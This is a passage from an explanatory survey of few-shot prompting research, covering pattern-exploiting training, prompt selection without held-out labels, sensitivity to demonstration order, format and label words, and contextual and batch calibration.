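Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do*, ran this method on the original GPT-3 with ten demonstrations. On WiC's development set, GPT-3 scored 60% when the examples were in plain text, 57% when they were in JSON, and 55% when they looked like computer code. OpenAI's own prompt had reached 55.3% on the same set, so the best version gained less than five points. With only 638 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two points. The 2020 prompt may have worked better than the ones in the rerun, but the rerun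 supports only a weaker claim, that GPT-3 could do the task somewhat better than chance when a prompt led it through the steps.

Newer models made a bigger difference. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023), the code and results that Brockman's company released, reports that GPT-4 scored 75% with ten demonstrations and 73% with none. The original GPT-3 scored 47% with none. Brockman warned that OpenAI might have trained the later models on the test questions, which would inflate their scores.

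### A small model that trains on the examples

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) fine-tuned ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters, on 32 examples per SuperGLUE task, the same number GPT-3 had. GPT-3 has 785 times as many parameters. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), combines prompt-like wording with fine-tuning.

ALBERT is a masked language model. It fills in a blank anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 only predicts what comes next. PET starts by turning each input into a text with a blank, using a template called a pattern. For a restaurant review, the pattern might be the review followed by "It was ___." A second component, the verbaliser, assigns a word to each possible answer, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The model gives each word a raw score s for the blank, and PET turns the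 scores into probabilities:

P(positive | review) = exp(s(great)) ÷ [exp(s(great)) + exp(s(terrible))]

If "great" scores 3 and "terrible" scores 1, the probability of a positive answer is about 0.88. The calculation uses only these two words' scores. When an answer has several tokens, the model first fills in the token it predicts with the highest probability, then predicts the rest.

Up to this point PET resembles zero-shot prompting. It then proceeds in three steps:

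1. For each combination of pattern and verbaliser, fine-tune three copies of the model on the 32 examples, so that the right word becomes more probable in the blank. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, has six combinations and therefore 18 models.
2. Have all these models label up to 20,000 further inputs that have no human labels. The labels are probabilities, such as 80% yes, and patterns that did better on the 32 examples before any training get more weight.
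3. Train one ordinary classifier on the newly labelled data.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations. Each model trains on inputs that other models labelled with high confidence, and the training set grows with each generation.

On the SuperGLUE test set, PET averaged 74.0 and iPET 75.4, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. So 175 billion parameters were not necessary to reach GPT-3's score with 32 labelled examples. The result is little evidence of whether a better prompt alone could have matched GPT-3, because PET changes the model's weights. It also needs a separate training run for every task, while GPT-3 used the same weights for all eight.

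Schick and Schütze compared prompting a small model with training it. They used XLNet because ALBERT can read only 512 tokens, too few for 32 examples. On CB, which tests whether one statement follows from another, XLNet scored 56.3% with the examples in its prompt and 88.7% after training with PET. On RTE, which tests the same skill, it scored 49.5% with the prompt and 60.4% after PET. XLNet gained much more from the examples through gradient updates than through its prompt.

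The wording mattered as well. On CB, RTE and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, PET averaged 66.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples, without patterns, averaged 43.0, and patterns without any labelled examples averaged 38.5, so PET needed both. The unlabelled text mattered less. Using all the fine-tuned models together, without the final classifier, gave a slightly higher average of 68.0, so the unlabelled inputs serve mainly to compress the many models into one. Even 18 copies of ALBERT have only about 4 billion parameters in total.

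PET's lead over GPT-3 is small compared with the effect of which 32 examples are used. With three different random sets, PET without the final classifier averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 across the three tasks, while GPT-3 averaged 65.4. It is fairer to call PET about as good as GPT-3 than to call it better. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Under the same conditions, PET averaged 71.8 with ALBERT and 52.0 with GPT-2, a left-to-right model somewhat larger than ALBERT. The two models differ in training data as well as reading direction, so the 20-point gap cannot be attributed to either one alone.

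WiC remained unsolved, with PET scoring 50.7% and iPET 49.3%. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on this task because it reads text in only one direction. PET and iPET used ALBERT, which reads in both directions, but this was evidently not enough to learn the task from 32 examples.

Schick and Schütze used no development set to adjust PET's settings. But they picked ALBERT because it was the best masked language model on SuperGLUE after training on the full datasets, and they could not have learned that from 32 examples.

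### Choosing a prompt without extra labels

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that researchers reported results "from a few examples" after using many more labelled examples to choose a prompt or a training setting. Brown and colleagues did this when choosing phrasings and numbers of demonstrations for GPT-3. Perez and colleagues call this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data, so the experimenter has to use them for every decision.

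If someone has five labelled film reviews and a dozen candidate templates, there are two standard ways to choose a template using only those five reviews. The first is cross-validation. Put four reviews in the prompt with their labels, have the model predict the label of the fifth, and record how improbable it found the right answer. Do this with each review in turn as the one left out, and average the results:

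CV = average over i of −log p(label i | input i, all the other labelled examples)

The template with the lowest value wins. The other method uses the principle of minimum description length, or MDL. The model predicts the first label with no demonstrations, the second after seeing one, the third after seeing two, and so on:

MDL = average over i of −log p(label i | input i, the labelled examples before i)

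The sum of the logarithms is the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the same model. A template that makes the labels more predictable allows a shorter message, and under the MDL principle it should also do better on new inputs. MDL takes less compute, since the model can produce all five predictions in one pass. For both methods, Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, so that a lucky order could not decide the result.

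"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested two ways of choosing a prompt, cross-validation and minimum description length (MDL), on nine models ranging from 82 million parameters up to GPT-3. It used LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was ___", which covers 41 kinds of fact with an average of about 12 candidate prompts each. The prompts the two methods picked were slightly better than a random choice, but they scored five to seven points below the prompt that did best on held-out examples and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

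The averages also obscure how often cross-validation picks a bad prompt. For models up to 6.7 billion parameters, it beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Across all sizes, it had a roughly 27% chance of picking a prompt about 13 points worse than average. With GPT-3, its choice was 40 points worse in about one case in twenty. Perez and colleagues tried penalising prompts with erratic results, using up to 40 labelled examples, and spending more computation, but none of these reliably helped.

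Perez and colleagues found the same problem on RTE, CB and WiC, where they chose among three or four hand-written prompts. The problem also affected fine-tuning. ADAPET, a successor to PET that also trains ALBERT on 32 examples, had reached 77.3 on SuperGLUE's validation set, with its settings tuned on validation examples. They reran it with 16 combinations of when to stop training and what share of words to mask. The best combination averaged 77.2 and a random one 73.9. Settings chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0, and those chosen by MDL scored 73.4. Without the extra validation labels for tuning, ADAPET falls below PET's 74.1 on the same set, so its apparent progress may have come from better tuning.

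### Were the earlier scores too high?

Perez and colleagues infer that earlier work "significantly overestimated" the few-shot ability of language models. They showed this for ADAPET by rerunning the method without the extra labels, but their evidence for GPT-3 is less direct. They did not repeat the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks with untuned prompts, and their gap of five to seven points comes from picking the best of a dozen prompts, whereas Brown and colleagues generally used one format per task.

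The LAMA gap may also be somewhat inflated. Many of the candidate prompts were generated automatically, by translating a sentence into another language and back or by collecting phrases from Wikipedia. A person writing a single prompt by hand would probably avoid the worst of these and do better than a random choice. The best prompt for each kind of fact is the one that scored highest on about 120 test questions, so part of its lead may be luck.

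A published few-shot score is therefore probably too high as a forecast of the results a user would get with ten labelled examples and no other data to test prompts on. It may be too low as a measure of what the model can do, since Reynolds and McDonell improved on OpenAI's zero-shot translation score with little effort. Nobody has measured how large either error is for GPT-3's 42-benchmark average.

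In Perez and colleagues' tests, smaller models with prompts chosen using held-out examples often beat larger models without such prompts. A better prompt can therefore replace a larger model, as can calibration, which corrects a model's output probabilities. But finding the better prompt takes labelled data that could also be used for fine-tuning, and a fair comparison would count that data among the resources used. nostalgebraist had made a similar complaint from practice, that few-shot prompting saves a few days of labelling but requires time to find the right prompt and a way to read the output.

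Tuning can distort comparisons between model sizes too. Prompts that suited one model worked reasonably well on models of similar size, but less well on models of very different size. If an experimenter tunes a prompt on the largest model and then uses it for all of them, part of the larger model's advantage comes from the tuning.

### Do examples still help newer models?

Almost all the models in these experiments were base models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined whether adding examples to a clear instruction still helps instruction-tuned models.

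In mathematics, adding examples to the prompt often doesn't help. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The examples were worked solutions, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and every prompt also told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Examples at first seemed to help on GSM8K because of how the answers were scored. The usual scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, which was often not the number in the box. The examples taught the models to end with "So the answer is" and a number, so the program identified their final answers more reliably.

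After Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring, eight examples did about as well as none or slightly worse on most of the stronger models, no matter how they chose the examples. The few gains were tiny, around 0.2 points in some cases. Examples with solutions written by stronger models worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat using no examples. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made almost no difference, which suggests that the model made little use of them.

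Examples still helped older and weaker models, even with correct scoring. LLaMA2-7B, from 2023, did significantly better with them, and so did LLaMA3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer than LLaMA2-7B and has less than a quarter of its parameters, did best without them. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model needs examples. The difference more likely comes from training, in which the newer models had already learned to write out solutions of this kind.

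*FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, reports similar results. Adding four or eight examples to the prompt barely changed the scores of instruction-tuned models and sometimes lowered them slightly, while some base models gained more than ten points. Instruction tuning seems to already provide much of the benefit that examples used to add.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, can do considerably worse with examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models with up to 32 billion parameters. The examples were detailed solutions to similar problems, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult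 science questions, accuracy fell by one to five points with one example and by four to eight with three.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The models copy steps from problems that only look similar, and they fail to transfer useful methods. In one case, the example forbade any two people from sitting next to each other. The new problem only forbade anyone from having neighbours on both sides, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example. Their other illustration is less persuasive, because the step the model supposedly copied was correct. The problem was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model used the idea that two sets of digits must each add up to 18. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 forces the two sums to be equal.

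The examples still helped when the model first identified which of their techniques applied to the new problem. In Wang and colleagues' own method, the model compares the example with the new problem, writes down the techniques that carry over, and then solves the problem without the example in view. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME 2025 with this method, up from 34% without examples. The extra steps use more computation, which can itself raise scores, but the method also outscored other methods that use more computation on each question.

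*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite result for a single example. On the 2024 AIME, one example raised the scores of several models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, including a 467% increase for the 32-billion-parameter version. For such a large increase to be possible, that model must have solved fewer than 18% of the problems without an example. That is suspiciously low for a reasoning model, so the example may mainly have fixed a problem with the zero-shot prompt or its scoring. In both studies, adding second and third examples tended to lower scores.

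Outside mathematics, the effect of examples varies from model to model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on sorting texts into topics such as business and world news. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did well without examples and gained little from them. Llama 3.1 8B could do the classification but needed examples to produce the required output format. Llama 4 Scout did best without examples, and Llama 3.3 70B's score fell and then recovered as the number of examples grew. The study sorts these results into four types of behaviour, but five models are too few to support that many types with confidence. The results do show that a larger model does not necessarily make better use of examples, even within one family, since Llama 3.1 8B gained from them and Llama 3.3 70B did not.

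*GRAD* (2025) also provides weak support for the older view that larger models use examples better. It describes a model that writes new demonstrations for each question. On questions similar to those the model had trained on, its demonstrations helped Qwen2.5-14B significantly. On less similar questions, smaller models did better with no demonstrations. The support is weak because the comparison changes both the type of question and the size of the model.

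Examples remain valuable when the prompt does not otherwise explain the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested recent commercial models on graphs whose points were named after fruits. The models had to work out the layout from the prompt and name the fruit two steps to the right, with reasoning turned off or set to low. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32. A control condition showed that the models were not just ruling out wrong answers. The instruction told them only to complete the pattern, so they could learn the rule only from the demonstrations. The experiment does not show whether a sentence stating the rule would have worked as well.

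## How far do the order, format and label words of a prompt move the score?

Brown and colleagues' scores average over many orders of the demonstrations, but a person using a language model usually has one prompt, with its demonstrations in one order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of order in *Calibrate Before Use*. They drew ten random sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on all 24 orders of each set, in the same format. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best fine-tuned models of the time.

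With only two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed. Both prompts pair the same inputs with the same labels, so the 37-point difference cannot come from the information in the examples about the task.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote 14 more formats for SST-2, including questions and answers, imitation web pages and sentences such as "The critics agreed that this movie was good". Some formats did better than others on average, but in all of them accuracy varied widely with the choice of the four examples. Several formats also changed the label words, for instance to "good" and "bad" or to "5" and "0" stars, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of template and labels.

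### Three biases towards particular answers

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. The first, majority-label bias, is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. When most of the four SST-2 demonstrations were positive, the model called most new reviews positive. It also repeated answers on LAMA, the benchmark of factual statements, where it has to produce a name or a place. Its answer matched one of the four demonstration answers in 50.2% of cases, although repeating one was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

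This bias helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a 14-topic classification task, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% with no examples and 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the example's label.

Recency bias, the tendency to repeat answers from the end of the prompt, can outweigh the bias toward the prompt's most common answer. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On LAMA, it repeated the answers from the first and second demonstrations about 8 percentage points more often than it should have, and those from the third and fourth 14 and 16 points more often. Recency bias is also consistent with the results for the pair of reviews above. The prompt that scored 51.3% ended with a negative example, and a model that labels almost everything negative gets about half of a balanced test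 right.

Common-token bias comes from pretraining and occurs even without demonstrations. A model that answers with a label word tends to favour words that are frequent in its training text. DBPedia has the same number of items for each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, so frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation in predictions.

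Majority-label bias, which Zhao and colleagues found in earlier models, also appears in newer ones. *BiasICL* (2025) reports it in models that read images as well as text. The rate at which these models diagnosed malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports the bias on SST-2 with four demonstrations, though it was weaker in the larger and the instruction-tuned versions.

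### Calibration with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the three biases usually shift all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave most reviews, good and bad, more than a 50% probability of being positive, but it gave the good ones higher probabilities than the bad ones. Accuracy would have been 94% if the cut-off had been 68% instead of 50%.

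Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled examples. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates it without any. The user keeps the whole prompt, demonstrations included, and replaces the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would call "N/A" positive and negative with equal probability, so any departure from 50% measures the bias of that particular prompt. The user then divides later probabilities by the ones recorded for "N/A":

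corrected score = P(label | prompt, test input) ÷ P(label | prompt, "N/A")

In a prompt with two demonstrations, a negative one followed by a positive one, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which leaves 38.2% for negative. Suppose that a new review then gets 60% positive and 40% negative (these two numbers are invented). The corrected scores are:

Positive: 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97

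Negative: 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05

The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the rule means answering "Positive" only when that label is more probable for the review than for "N/A", which moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%. A different order or format would change the probability for "N/A", and the user would have to measure it again.

On three datasets, Brown and colleagues divided by an answer's probability after "Answer:" alone. Contextual calibration keeps the demonstrations in the prompt when it measures the divisor, so it also corrects for the biases they create.

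The choice of empty input makes some difference. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string because that combination did best on AGNews, a dataset of news articles to be sorted into four topics, and they used it unchanged on all the other datasets. Their method therefore relies slightly on labelled data, though much less than choosing a prompt with held-out examples does.

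### How much of the size gap was bias?

The table shows accuracy with four examples in the prompt, averaged over five random sets of examples. The TREC task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a number or a person. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, give the 175-billion-parameter model's lead over the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

| Task | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion, calibrated | 175 billion | 175 billion, calibrated | Gap before | Gap after |
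|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 34.5 | 14.4 |
| AGNews | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| TREC | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| DBPedia | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| RTE | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| CB | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

On SST-2, calibration removed more than half of the larger model's lead. The smaller model could tell good reviews from bad ones much better than its uncalibrated score suggested, while the larger model was already at 93.6% and had little room to improve. On AGNews, both models had a strong bias, and correcting it helped them about equally, so the gap shrank only from 17.7 to 14.8 points. The gap between the two models widened on CB.

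Calibration reduced the average gap between the large and small models across the six tasks from 21.1 to 15.6 points, leaving about three quarters of the larger model's advantage. The calibrated small model beat the uncalibrated large one on AGNews and CB, but on the other four tasks the large model scored higher even without calibration.

Calibration also changes the apparent effect of adding examples. On SST-2, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 67.3% with one example to 59.1% with four and 54.0% with eight. After calibration, it rose from 79.1% to 79.9% and 82.0%. The additional examples had evidently made the bias worse while adding a little useful information.

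The larger model's scores varied more across the five sets of examples on three of the six tasks (CB, AGNews and RTE) and less on the other three. On CB, the standard deviation was 19.4 points for the larger model and 11.9 for the smaller one. Five sets give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues did not balance the labels within each set, so some of the variation comes from uneven label counts, which a careful user could avoid.

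### When the empty question has content

Contextual calibration works only if "N/A" is neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Batch Calibration* that it often isn't in tasks with two pieces of text. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the two match perfectly and the model leans towards yes. Dividing by that inflated probability of yes introduces a new bias. With one example per class, contextual calibration lowered the score of Google's PaLM 2-S on one such task, QNLI, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

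Their alternative uses real test inputs, without labels. The user runs the prompt on a batch of them, averages the log-probability of each label over the batch and subtracts the average:

corrected score = log P(label | prompt, input) − average of log P(label | prompt, input) over the batch

The measured benefit of model size also depends on the choice of calibration method. Across 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without calibration, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. The larger PaLM 2-L averaged 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%. Its lead fell from 9.0 to 6.7 points with batch calibration but rose to 15.4 with contextual calibration, which lowered the smaller model's score and raised the larger one's.

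GPT-3 had failed on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without calibration, both PaLM 2 models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. After batch calibration they scored 61.1% and 64.8%. The models evidently had some information about whether the meanings matched, but a bias towards one answer kept it from showing in their scores.

Batch calibration needs several test inputs at once, although about ten were enough in these experiments. It also pushes the answers towards an even split, which is wrong when one answer is correct more often than the others. On two paraphrase tasks it lowered PaLM 2-L's score by about three points. Both methods, like most such corrections, were designed for single-token labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that multi-token labels introduce a further bias that depends on their length.

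### Good orders do not carry over between models

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that a good order of demonstrations for one model can be a poor one for another. They took four balanced SST-2 demonstrations and tested all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion parameters. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

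They also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models rank the orders identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters was 0.05. This is weaker evidence than the 37-point drop between the two GPT-2 models, because the largest model did well on SST-2 in nearly every order, and a ranking of almost equal scores is mostly noise.

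Four balanced demonstrations can have six patterns of labels, such as positive, positive, negative, negative. Lu and colleagues found no pattern that worked well across models. If all models had the same recency bias, they would all do worse on patterns that end with the same label twice. The bias that Zhao and colleagues measured in one GPT-3 model therefore probably varies in strength, and perhaps in direction, from model to model.

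Lu and colleagues then ran 11 classification tasks with several sets of examples. Between the 2.7- and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation of the scores fell on eight tasks, including from 10.7 to 0.6 points on SST-2 and from 12.9 to 0.7 on another set of film reviews. It rose on CB, RTE and Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective. On those three the smaller model scored about 50%, roughly what it would get by always giving the same answer, so a bad order could hardly lower its score. Sensitivity to order may be greatest when a model can do a task but not yet reliably. They could afford to test the largest model on only two sets of examples, with 12 orders of each, so its figures are less certain.

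With bad orders, the model gave nearly everything the same label. Calibration raised the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but left large differences between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for an order that avoided this pattern, using no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

For each order, they first let the model continue the prompt, so that it wrote new reviews of its own. They pooled these reviews and threw away the labels that the model had attached to them, since many would be wrong. They then had the model classify the whole pool once with each order and calculated the entropy of its answers:

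entropy = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of the pool that received that label. An even split between two labels gives an entropy of 0.69, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33, and a single label for everything gives 0. The method keeps the four orders with the highest entropy. A second version averages the entropy of the individual predictions instead, which rejects orders that make the model overconfident.

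The first version raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms, and the second by 9.6%. On SST-2, the method raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%, compared with 88.9% for the best orders. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, it raised average accuracy only from 78.0% to 80.2%, compared with 89.8% for the best orders, but it cut the standard deviation from 10.7 to 4.2 points. It makes sense that the spread shrank more than the average rose, because lopsided answers reliably indicate a bad order, but evenly split answers can still all be wrong. Like batch calibration, the method also assumes that the labels should be roughly balanced.

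### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Changing the format can matter even when the words stay the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, fixed the demonstrations and their order and varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some of their largest effects came from a single change:

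| Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" instead of "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row is to sort passages into four types of stereotype, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% is too far below that to be explained by the model not knowing the answers. Most likely the colons pushed the model towards a label that was rarely correct, a format bias of the kind that Zhao and colleagues had described. In the second and third rows, adding a space raised the score on one task and removing a space raised it on another, so no simple rule about spaces would have helped.

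These are extreme cases from a large search. For a typical task, Sclar and colleagues found a difference of 7.5 points between the best and the worst of ten random formats, a measure they call the spread. Only 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by five points or more when they scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, though 24% did when they matched the text that the model wrote.

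The spread between the best and worst formats can only grow as an experimenter tries more of them. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was probably the more stable model, since its spread was smaller even though it was scored with the method that usually gives larger spreads. But its spread reached 56 points on one task.

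Differences of this size can change whether a bigger model scores higher than a smaller one. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one model won by at least two points in one format, the other won by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. Formats that worked better on one model also did not reliably work better on another. When one format beat another on the 7-billion-parameter version, it also did so on the 13-billion version 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

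Later studies found the same problem in newer, instruction-tuned models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied one character of the prompt format across 30 options, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.9% with an exclamation mark and 35.0% with a question mark. In another, 29 of the 30 characters gave scores within about two and a half points of each other, and the question mark was the exception, at 65.0%. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which compared four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, also reports that sensitivity differs sharply between models.

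More capable models seem to be less sensitive to how a prompt is written, but the trend is uneven. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no format was best everywhere and GPT-4, the stronger model, still showed some sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites results for the chat versions of LLaMA-2, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with model size, from 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 15.6 at 70 billion.

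Sadrieh's own experiments, on four models from two families, help explain why good formats are hard to predict. A phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between the phrasing and the question, and the share was more than 70% on WiC and ANLI. A new phrasing typically fixes some answers and breaks others, so the overall score can stay almost the same even when many answers change.

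### Changing only the label words

Zhao and colleagues changed the label words together with the rest of the template, while Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, changed only the labels and kept the sentences and template the same. They labelled SST-2 sentences with pairs of opposites such as "strong" and "weak". They tested two ordinary language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and three diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

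The table shows how often the two ordinary models gave the first label of each pair when the prompt had eight demonstrations that alternated between the labels. The first label was correct half of the time.

| Label words | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% |
| rich / poor | 99% | 50% |

Guo and Yuan call it label collapse when a model gives almost the same answer whatever the input. All five models collapsed on some pairs of labels. The demonstrations were balanced, so majority-label bias cannot be the cause. The effect of a pair also depended on the model, as with "rich" and "poor". Only "strong" and "weak" worked well for all five models.

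Llama-3 did surprisingly badly with "positive" and "negative", the natural labels for this task. In 2021, GPT-3 scored 93.6% with the same labels and half as many demonstrations. Guo and Yuan used only one template, and it probably contributed to the result. Their figures are good evidence that label words can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

The collapse sometimes also depended on the order of the demonstrations. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels, Llama-3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time when the labels alternated in the prompt. When the same demonstrations came in pairs with the same label, it answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. For label pairs with a stronger bias, none of the orders tested made a difference.

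If common-token bias explains the collapse, a model should collapse towards the more frequent label word. Guo and Yuan checked 14 cases in which one word was at least two and a half times as common as the other, and this prediction was right in seven, no better than chance. The model's preference before it saw any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction of the collapse in 33 of 45 cases. So models do have prior preferences among label words, but word frequency does not explain them in these models.

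Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 collapsed cases. Batch calibration brought all 45 back to an even split and restored accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model could still tell the inputs apart, but a constant bias hid this ability. In the other nine, the model's predictions were not useful even after the bias was removed.

### Does order matter as much as the choice of examples?

Most research on improving demonstrations has looked for better examples, on the assumption that their order is secondary. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of selection and order. For each task, they made ten sets of demonstrations and put every set into the same ten orders, which gave 100 scores. They measured the effect of order by how much the scores varied when the same examples were reordered, and the effect of selection by how much they varied across sets in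 the same order.

The experiments covered classification, school mathematics and other tasks, using open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5. The standard deviation of the score averaged 1.97 points when the same examples were reordered and 2.25 points when different examples were chosen. Changing the examples therefore produced only about 14% more variation than reordering them.

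Two features of the design bring the measured effects of example selection and order closer together. Each test used 500 questions, which adds some chance variation to both effects and so pulls their ratio towards one. Li and colleagues also sorted each set of examples by label first, to define "the same order" across different sets. In classification, a given order therefore always produces the same sequence of labels. Shuffling changes that sequence, which can trigger a recency bias, but replacing the examples leaves it unchanged. This may be why selection mattered only 9% more than order in classification but 46% more in tasks where the model writes out an answer.

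Both effects are much smaller than the swings of 2021, but they are measured as standard deviations, which are always smaller than the gap between the best and worst results. Some effects are still large. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orders on DBPedia, and GPT-5 Nano had one of 6.1.

In some families, larger models were less sensitive to order. The effect of order fell from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 in the largest, and from 2.0 to 1.2 between the two Gemma-2 models. In the Llama 3 family, the effect was highest in the largest model, mainly because of DBPedia. GPT-5 Nano, at 2.3 points, was more sensitive to order than most of the open models, and order affected it more than selection did. Li and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5, so their results do not show how sensitive the leading models of 2025 were.

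With enough labelled held-out examples, a good order was easy to find, but it did not help on another task. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the best order raised the average score from 40.0%, the score for a random order, to 43.9%. The order that had worked best on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored only 40.0% on GSM8K.

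## Does prompt sensitivity lie in the model or in the scoring?

Changing the prompt format can change a model's score even when the substance of its answer stays the same. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities of fixed answer strings or search the output for an exact match. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it gives the right answer in other words, and how often that happens depends on the prompt. If most prompt sensitivity arises this way, better scoring should remove most of it.

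### How synonyms take probability from the right answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the problem for multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub" is a more common way to say much the same thing, so any probability given to "bathtub" is lost to "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but chose "Canada" over "U.S. of A.".

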